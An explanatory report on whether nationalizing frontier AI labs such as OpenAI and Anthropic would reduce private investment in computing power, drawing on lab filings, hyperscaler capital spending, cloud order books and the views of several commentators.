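# Would nationalizing AI labs choke the private investment behind compute growth?

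## What does nationalizing an AI lab mean, and why might investors care?

Nationalization means a state takes ownership of a company, or takes control so complete that the owners no longer decide what it builds or sells. Governments have done this to railways, oil fields, banks and steelworks. In 2026 the idea reached mainstream American politics as a proposal for frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for public ownership of half of the large AI companies, and that President Donald Trump was also open to partial government ownership.

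Most of the debate over nationalizing AI labs concerns safety, national security and who gets rich. A narrower question is how it would affect investment in computing power. Frontier AI runs on specialized chips in very large data centers, and private companies pay for most of them because they expect a profit. If a takeover of the labs ended that expectation, the supply of new computing power might shrink just when the state had made it a national priority.

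### The companies behind a model

A frontier lab typically rents much of its hardware from cloud companies. The largest are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which build and own data centers and have other big businesses to fund them. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on debt. A cloud company may own its buildings or lease them from a data-center landlord, who provides the shell, the cooling and the power connection. Banks and bondholders lend to many of these projects, as do private credit funds and insurers, which lend outside the banks and the public bond markets. A chipmaker, most often Nvidia, sells the processors.

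Alphabet operates at several points in this chain. It owns Google DeepMind, runs a cloud business and designs its own AI chips. A state that wanted to nationalize DeepMind would have to separate it from Alphabet or also take over Alphabet's search and advertising businesses.

Labs use chips to train models and then to run the finished models for users. Running them, which is called serving or inference, earns the revenue. Users pay the lab, the lab pays the cloud company, and the cloud company pays its landlords, lenders and suppliers. Spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. Most of it falls due before the first user pays anything, and the owner needs years of rent to recover it. A decision to build therefore depends on a forecast of what customers will pay several years later and who will be allowed to collect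 it.

The labs themselves also need outside money. In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering, which would depend on market conditions. Such shares give investors a claim on the company's future profits.

### The worry in three premises

The case that nationalization would choke investment is short enough to set out in full:

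1. **Funding.** Frontier computing power keeps growing only while somebody keeps paying for new chips, buildings and power.
2. **Returns.** The companies, shareholders and lenders who pay today will go on paying only if they expect a return that justifies the risk.
3. **Takeover.** Nationalization removes those returns or caps them.

It follows that nationalization cuts private investment. But the state might pay for computing power instead, so concluding that its growth would slow requires also assuming that public money would arrive too late or in too small an amount.

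The funding premise is about new capacity. Existing chips would still work after a takeover, and a state that put several labs' chips under one program (pooling) could use more of them in a single training run. Any loss would come later, if new data centers weren't built.

More of the dispute is about the takeover premise, because "those returns" belong to different people. A state could take a lab from its shareholders and still pay the lab's cloud bills on time, in which case the cloud company, its landlord and its lenders would receive what they had expected. They would suffer if the new owner cancelled contracts, forced down the rent or stopped selling the model, or if they began to fear that their own property was next. Economists call this fear expropriation risk, meaning investors' estimate of the chance that the state will take an asset or its returns for less than they are worth.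 It can affect spending before any takeover happens, and at companies that the state never interferes with.

### Five forms of state control

Governments can control a company in many ways without owning it. The table lists five, ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest because a refused license can cost a lab's owners far more than a small state shareholding.

| Form of control | Who owns the chips | Who can sell the model | Who bears losses | Premise it touches |
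|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and export controls | Private companies, as before | The lab, to the customers the state permits | Private investors, including losses from a refused license | Takeover, in part: sales become less certain |
| Minority stake | Private companies | The lab | All shareholders, the state among them | Takeover, if the state underpays; funding, if it puts in new cash |
| Profit sharing | Private companies | The lab | Private investors, unless the state agrees to share losses too | Takeover: the state takes a slice of the gains or caps them |
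| Contractor status | The firm or the state, depending on the contract | The state decides; the firm may keep civilian sales | The state if it reimburses costs; the firm if the price is fixed | Returns: a contract payment replaces market profit; funding, if the state buys the equipment |
| Full ownership | The state owns the lab's chips; rented chips stay private unless it takes those as well | The state | Taxpayers from then on; former owners, to the extent that compensation falls short | Takeover, in full; funding, because the state must now find the money |

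Licensing doesn't change who owns a lab, but it matters to investors because a state that can block a model's release can cut off the revenue meant to pay for hardware. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen intervention coming. If investors did expect it, the prices they paid already reflected some of the risk.

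The effect of a minority stake on investors depends almost entirely on the price the state pays. If the state receives half of a $100 billion lab for nothing, the existing owners are left with $50 billion. If it instead pays $100 billion in cash for newly issued shares, the lab is worth $200 billion, the existing owners' half is still worth $100 billion, and the lab has the new cash to spend on chips. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that even a "voluntary" deal would come on ordinary market terms, because the government influences the companies' costs and growth through contracts, antitrust and data-center policy. It adds that investors would start looking for firms that Washington favors. That would redirect private money toward those labs, which is a different harm from reducing the total invested.

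A small government stake might reassure shareholders. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, and suggests that giving up some equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced breakup. Kalash would keep the state passive by having a separate public fund hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and by not promising to rescue the company if it failed.

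Profit sharing can deter investors even when it looks mild, depending on which profits the state takes. Suppose an investment has a one in ten chance of returning twenty times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average, it doubles the investor's stake. If the state keeps everything above eight times the money, the average return drops to 0.8 of the stake, and a sensible investor stays away, even though the cap would apply only one time in ten. Backers of frontier labs are making roughly this kind of bet. A flat share of profits with no cap would deter them less.

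A contractor can remain legally private while the state directs most of its work. If the firm owns the equipment and sells the results to the government, it still has to raise capital and will want a contract long enough to repay it. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state pays for and owns the facility, and a private firm runs it for a fee. Chip purchases then depend on whether Congress funds them rather than on whether shareholders expect a profit.

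When the state takes full ownership of an asset, the former owners' loss depends on the compensation share, which is the fraction of the asset's value that the state pays them. They lose little if the state pays full value, except the hope of future gains that the valuation left out. If it pays nothing, they lose everything, and owners of similar assets notice.

### Who expects a takeover, and who wants one

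The best-known forecast of a state-led effort comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in "The Project," part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected some form of government program by 2027 or 2028, arguing that a startup cannot keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models and that no chief executive should have sole charge of what might be a decisive weapon. The program could stop short of literal nationalization and resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it could be a joint venture among cloud companies, labs and the government, into which the labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Once the danger had passed, the companies could pursue civilian uses, much as Boeing drew on its military bombers for the 707 airliner.

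For investors, the important detail is who pays. In his essay, Aschenbrenner envisions Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power, so the funding premise holds in his account, with the government supplying the money. As a precedent for the speed, he cites the trillions that Congress approved within weeks when Covid struck in 2020. He says much less about what the cloud companies would earn, or whether they would build at their own expense in the years before the money came. At the end of 2026 the labs are still separate companies.

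A rival forecast, called "soft nationalization", is that the government will increase its control step by step, through inspections, security clearances, limits on customers, board seats and perhaps shareholdings, and will take outright ownership only as a last resort. Its proponents point to the size of the companies, the legal and political fight that shareholders would put up, and the risk of losing America's technological lead. They also argue that owning a lab adds little if Washington can decide who may use its models and how the lab must guard them. One reply is that these obstacles are large only by peacetime standards, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would find a way around them. If the gradualists are right, investors face a long series of smaller decisions, each of which may reduce their returns, with no clear sign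 of where the process stops, rather than the loss of their property on a single day. Kalash uses the word "nationalization" more loosely still, counting subsidies and export controls, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun.

Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants full nationalization without compensation. In the Zeteo column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. Many readers took this for a plea to bail the companies out, and one pointed to the large sums that France paid for its nationalizations of the 1980s. Ackerman answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026) that the owners "should get nothing", and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national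 defense. Taking the labs without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman treats nationalization as a matter of sovereignty, which would justify losing private investment. That loss is harder to dismiss for someone who wants the state to own the labs so that it can build faster.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC in September 2026 that AI labs face unlimited liability, both for any catastrophe their models might cause and for the use of clients' confidential data. He said their only way out is to tell the government, "Nationalize us, please". *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026) reports his view that if a lab handed over half of itself, its value would collapse, then collapse again when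 officials joined the board, and that its investors might be the ones getting swindled. Karp had predicted in June that full nationalization would come within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

Karp is guessing at other people's motives, and the evidence on them is mixed. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mused in public that building human-level AI might be better as a government project. But Anthropic's preparations for a share sale look odd for a company hoping for a takeover. Karp's answer was that the sale may never happen. The point about liability holds whether or not he is right about motives. If a lab's shareholders already face ruinous lawsuits, a state that took over the liabilities along with the shares would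 be removing a loss as well as a gain, and anyone assessing the takeover premise would need to count both.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of nationalization. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer groups outright ownership with small equity "partnerships" because officials in both cases choose which firms and uses of the technology deserve support. Thierer warns of weaker competition, political favoritism, lost ground against foreign rivals and pressure on speech. On foreign rivalry, Thierer argues that private capital spending has fed American growth and technological leadership, and expects government direction to erode it. The historical cases are mainly airlines and communications, where regulation protected incumbents and kept newcomers out. They show how political control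 can make an industry stagnate, but not how much data-center spending would be lost or whether a passive 5 percent stake would do nearly as much harm as a seizure. Thierer would rather rely on broad taxes and general rules. A tax on profits also lowers returns, but investors can see the rate in advance and factor it into the price they pay.

All of these arguments assume that private money is plentiful until the state interferes. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders start from the opposite case, in which investors abandon the labs before the state steps in. Because shareholders would already have left, a takeover could hardly drive them away, but it might still unsettle the cloud companies and lenders that had built data centers for the labs to rent.

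## Who pays for frontier computing power?

Cloud companies put up most of the money for frontier computing power, and the labs repay them with money from customers and shareholders. Outsiders long had to estimate the amounts, but in October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts so it could sell shares, and these show in detail one lab's part in the payments.

### One dollar, from the customer to the chip order

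When a software firm pays to have Anthropic's Claude models write code, the money may well reach a cloud company first. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent a little under 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the computing and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion. The second-quarter share was 48 cents of each dollar, based on figures in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

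Most of those 60 cents go to the companies that own the machines. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Cloud companies use part of the rent they collect to recover what they spent on equipment and buildings. Google spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers (including their chips) and networking equipment, and the other 35 percent on data centers (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

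A state that took over Anthropic today would get its models, staff, large bank balance and rental contracts, but hardly any chips. That is starting to change under a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the building and power and run the site, while Anthropic pays for the chips, mostly through leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years.

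The lab commits first, by signing a contract for capacity that often doesn't exist yet. The cloud company or its landlord is the first to spend large amounts of cash, and may use that contract to borrow it. The lab starts paying when the supplier hands over working machines. Customers pay last, as they use the model.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is roughly equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue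 of about $68 billion.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. By June 2026 they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic is trying to move large customers onto fixed multi-year deals by offering lower prices.

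How long the owner takes to recover its money depends on what it bought. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers between seven and forty. A company that spends $6 billion on servers with a six-year life needs $1 billion a year to recover the purchase price, before electricity, interest or any profit. The lab's shareholders have no repayment date, since they own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. They take the first losses if AI sales disappoint, and the cloud companies and their lenders lose money next if the lab can't pay its bills.

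### What the four largest hyperscalers spend

Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Microsoft's quarterly number from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

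| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Full-year forecast in January | Full-year forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. In October, only Microsoft cut its forecast, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

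Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the rest went to its other businesses, such as retail and delivery. The cloud divisions also buy servers for ordinary storage, databases and websites. Not all of the AI chips are used for frontier AI, either. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 this work used about as many of Meta's chips as frontier AI did. The $720 to $740 billion therefore overstates what these four companies spend on frontier AI. It also leaves out other builders, including neoclouds and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI and has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

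The hyperscalers would keep the profits of their older businesses if a lab failed or the state took it, but that cushion is shrinking. Quarterly free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) is now negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. By June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). So even the richest builders depend to some extent on investors who believe in the returns.

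### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and raise

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times what it was a year earlier, while Anthropic's was $16.96 billion. Dina warns against comparing these totals directly. When a cloud partner sells access to Claude, Anthropic books the sale as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some such sales, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

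Customers now pay for most of Anthropic's computing, while OpenAI still depends on investors for much of its own. By its own adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the quarter, spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and investors' money covered the difference. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but it made a profit excluding share-based pay and some other items.

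Much of OpenAI's spending goes to computing. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, Epoch AI reported in May. That plan averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which is consistent with third-quarter results that imply total costs of about $21 billion. Anthropic's computing bill is smaller but has been growing faster, by a factor of about four a year since 2023, compared with three for OpenAI, according to You's analysis.

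OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 in a deal that valued it at $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, has completed the first $11 billion, and has put off any stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

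Anthropic held the largest share sale on record on November 19, though Karp had suggested it might never happen. The company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public and arranged to sell another $26 billion privately to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). It was worth $1.5 trillion at the sale price (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*) and more than $2 trillion when trading opened.

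These deals brought the two labs about $305 billion between March and November. Some of that is the suppliers' own money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy Anthropic's products and compete with it, have also invested in it and rent computing to it, so a dollar that Google invests in Anthropic may come back to Google as rent. The labs' fundraising and the hyperscalers' capital spending can't be added together to get the total investment in AI, because the same dollar can appear in both.

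So far, OpenAI has been spending the money it raises from shareholders, while Anthropic has kept most of what it raised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in October. After the listing, it should have well over $200 billion, about three times its obligations for the next twelve months. The money gives suppliers some assurance that Anthropic can pay even if sales slow.

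If fear of nationalization stopped investors from buying new shares, OpenAI would be affected sooner than Anthropic. It would have to cut its computing or borrow more, unless the state provided the money. Anthropic could keep paying from sales and savings for a few years, but its present cash doesn't cover its obligations of $451.6 billion through 2030.

### How much of the world's AI computing the labs use

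Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It calls this estimate more tentative than its usual data.

The calculation uses H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running by then if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

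The evidence for the labs' share of computing power is uneven. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming a mix of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill produced a similar figure. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimated one million or more from an internal OpenAI memo about its rival, the size of one large Amazon campus in Indiana, and reports of Anthropic's cloud spending. xAI probably had 600,000 to 700,000, nearly all at its two Colossus data centers in Memphis. Together the three labs had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the world's working capacity. Including the computing power that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services might add up to 5 percentage points.

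The hardest part of the estimate is Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI assumes, as a first guess, that their labs use roughly half of it, or about 15 percent of the world total. Adding this to the other leading labs' use gives a combined share of about 35 to 50 percent. If the Google and Meta labs used two thirds of their parent companies' chips, the total could pass one half. The estimate also leaves out any frontier work inside Microsoft and Amazon. It supports the claim that a lot of AI computing lay outside the leading labs, but it is less certain that those labs used under half.

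The figure is also a year old, and the labs' share has probably grown since then. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The world's stock of computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. It cautions that a few years of data are too little to establish a reliable trend.

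A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips only if the lab takes chips that others would have used. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of a second site. Such deals become harder to find as the labs' share of the world's chips rises. Eventually the labs can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their computing power every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A government takeover that slowed construction would therefore probably do less harm at first, while labs could still rent other users' chips, than a few years later.

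### Why investors pay in steps

Investors are adding computing power in steps, though its value might seem to justify buying far more at once. GATE, an economic model of AI, implies that the best investment today would be $25 trillion. Epoch AI called that result dubious in a 2025 essay and gave two reasons why investors move more gradually.

Nobody knows what the returns on frontier computing power will be, which gives investors a reason to fund it in stages. Suppose a $1 trillion program has an even chance of paying back $1.6 trillion or nothing. Paying for it all at once loses $200 billion on average. If investors can instead spend the first $100 billion, see which outcome they are heading for, and stop if it is the bad one, they lose $100 billion half the time and make $600 billion the other half, for an average gain of $250 billion. The option to stop turns a bad investment into a good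 one. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, without such a sequence of smaller tests, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

The other reason is lead time, the delay between planning a project and using it. Bigger projects require things that take longer to build:

| What the lab needs | Size of investment | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
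| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time investors wait to learn whether their investment paid off, so they make the next one later. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

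The slowdown hasn't shown up in spending yet. When Epoch AI wrote the essay, it estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026. A lab can avoid some of the wait by renting capacity that others have already built, and fast-growing sales encouraged investors early. But Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that construction times are a real limit. Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times might shrink, since xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days and a determined government might speed up other projects.

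Anthropic is similarly cautious in its contracts about paying for everything at once. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side may end early. Only $4.3 billion of this falls before October 2027. Starting in early 2027, either side may end the SpaceX deals, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose much of the computing power it expects later in the decade without anyone breaking a contract.

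After a takeover, data centers that were nearly finished would probably still open, and total capacity might keep rising for a year or two. But Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost, and an owner can order them long after construction starts. A nervous owner could finish the shell and leave most of the budget unspent, unless it had already committed to buying the equipment.

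## How much cloud-company spending depends on the labs?

If the US government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the world's AI chips would still belong to other companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those companies could keep building if their other businesses produced enough cash, or if investors still expected enough customers.

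The labs' rent covers only a small part of today's construction costs. Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter and OpenAI's planned $12.5 billion add up to about a tenth of the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that rent also goes to other suppliers. The rest of the money for construction has to come from other customers, older businesses and outside investors.

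### Where the cash comes from

Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising. In the third quarter, Alphabet's Google Services division, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Google Cloud made $11.1 billion, three times as much as a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

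Amazon depends more on its cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit (Amazon, 2026). The rest came from its retail divisions, whose sales include $19.6 billion of advertising (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). Microsoft made $45.9 billion from a mix of office software, cloud services, Windows and games (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1* earnings release).

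The companies have already spent these profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier. About three quarters of the decline came from Amazon and Alphabet. Their own accounts show that Amazon went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion, and that Alphabet's free cash flow fell 73 percent to $19.7 billion. That leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta combined, and Meta's free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter.

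Amazon's cash from operations rose 29 percent over the year to $168.3 billion, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly for AI. Alphabet's third quarter is harder to interpret because its cash from operations fell 13 percent to $42.3 billion, which was $9.1 billion less than its capital expenditure of $51.4 billion. A $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion build-up of inventory explain most of that shortfall. Without them, cash from operations would have roughly covered capital expenditure, so AI spending would still have used up Alphabet's spare cash.

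Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, and bought back no stock. Its plans imply capital expenditure of $63 to $73 billion in the final quarter. Its free cash flow for 2026 would be positive only if cash from operations jumps to at least $68 billion in those three months.

Investors have limited patience with this spending. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after it published its results, erasing $500 billion of market value, even though cloud revenue had more than doubled. The shares fell partly because growth in Search had slowed. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent, while Microsoft's rose. Microsoft was also the exception on cash, since its operating profit roughly matched its capital expenditure and it still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders.

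Amazon and Alphabet no longer have spare cash to build data centers, so their next ones depend much more on the rent they expect to collect.

### The labs' share of the order books

Cloud companies report their backlog, which is revenue they have under contract but have not yet earned. The labs' share of that backlog is the best public measure of how much the companies' future spending depends on the labs.

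AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing by supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Amazon $248 billion. OpenAI has promised Oracle about $300 billion. Microsoft's contracts also total about $300 billion, including OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to the Azure cloud service. These figures are face values, so they include some computing the labs have already used and some they may never order.

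Google's figure has to be estimated because Alphabet doesn't name its largest customers. Of the $276.2 billion or more that Anthropic has promised to spend with the three big cloud companies, at least $110 billion is for AWS, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Microsoft's part can't be much more than $50 billion, given OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contracts. That leaves roughly $115 billion or more for Google.

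| Company | Total order book | Contracts with the two labs | Labs' approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | up to $300 billion | up to 44% |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion (September 2026) | $248 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | $568 billion (September 2026) | $115 billion or more | 20% or more |
| Oracle | $550 billion (early 2026) | $300 billion | 55% |

Together, the two labs account for about two fifths of the four order books. Press reports quoted in Parekh's *AI* put their share above half when the total was about $2 trillion. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that OpenAI alone made up 45 percent of Microsoft's order book in February, which is similar to the figure in the table. The order-book totals for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle come from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) and Calcbench's *Oracle* (2026).

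The labs account for an even larger share of the growth in orders. Microsoft's order book has grown by $285 billion since late 2025, when it stood at $392 billion (S&P Global, 2025). OpenAI's Azure commitment equals nearly nine tenths of that increase.

Contracted revenue is a weak guide to next year's cash, though. MZ (2026), a pseudonymous former Azure salesperson who owns Microsoft shares, used Amazon's filings to work out when the revenue is due. In June 2025, AWS had $195 billion of contracted revenue, due in an average of 4.0 years. A year later it had $496 billion, due in an average of 6.4 years. Multiplying each amount by its years, and dividing the difference by the $301 billion added, gives an average of almost eight years for the new contracts. A ten-year contract used at a steady rate would average five. Customers therefore expect to use most of the new capacity near the end of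 their contracts, and some of the chips may not exist yet.

Customers also haven't paid for much of it in advance. MZ found that Amazon held only $24.9 billion in prepayments in total, including Prime memberships. Microsoft now mentions "potential renegotiation of commitments" when it explains how it estimates its order book.

Cloud companies haven't yet bought most of the equipment for these contracts, so a takeover would leave them with fewer idle chips than the headline totals suggest. But they could also still decide not to buy the equipment, which would add to the damage.

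The cloud companies' legal protection varies. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave its deals with the three big cloud companies if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. If a government bought a lab's shares, the lab would still be bound by its contracts. If the government seized only the models and the staff, the cloud companies might be left with claims against a company that had little left to pay them with.

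### How exposed is each company?

Microsoft could survive without OpenAI, but it would have much less reason to build more computing capacity. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11 percent of total revenue (Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That is equivalent to 30 percent of Azure's $33.2 billion in revenue (Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), though the $10 billion also includes a share of OpenAI's own sales. MZ concludes that Microsoft would be fine without OpenAI. But Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent. Both can be right because AI accounts for much of what Microsoft is building but is still a small part of its business.

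Google's dependence on the labs shows up sooner. MZ cites a UBS estimate that the labs will supply 27 percent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026. MZ uses that estimate to calculate that the labs provided 40 to 53 percent of the division's growth over the past year. Alphabet also expects to turn just over half of its order book into revenue within two years, much faster than Amazon.

Oracle is the most exposed, since it has no advertising or retail business to fall back on and had $262 billion of lease commitments that were not yet on its balance sheet in early 2026. Its share price already moves on news about OpenAI. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well short of the $70 billion figure that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6 percent that day and CoreWeave's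 fell 8 percent. The gap reflected a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales, not a loss of customers. Other news may have contributed to the falls, but they are what one would expect if investors treat OpenAI's revenue as the source of Oracle's.

### What the hyperscalers own of the labs

In a takeover, the cloud companies would also lose the value of their shares in the labs unless the state paid for them. Microsoft's stake of roughly 25 percent in OpenAI was worth about $213 billion at the valuation investors agreed to in March. It would be worth $312 billion at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

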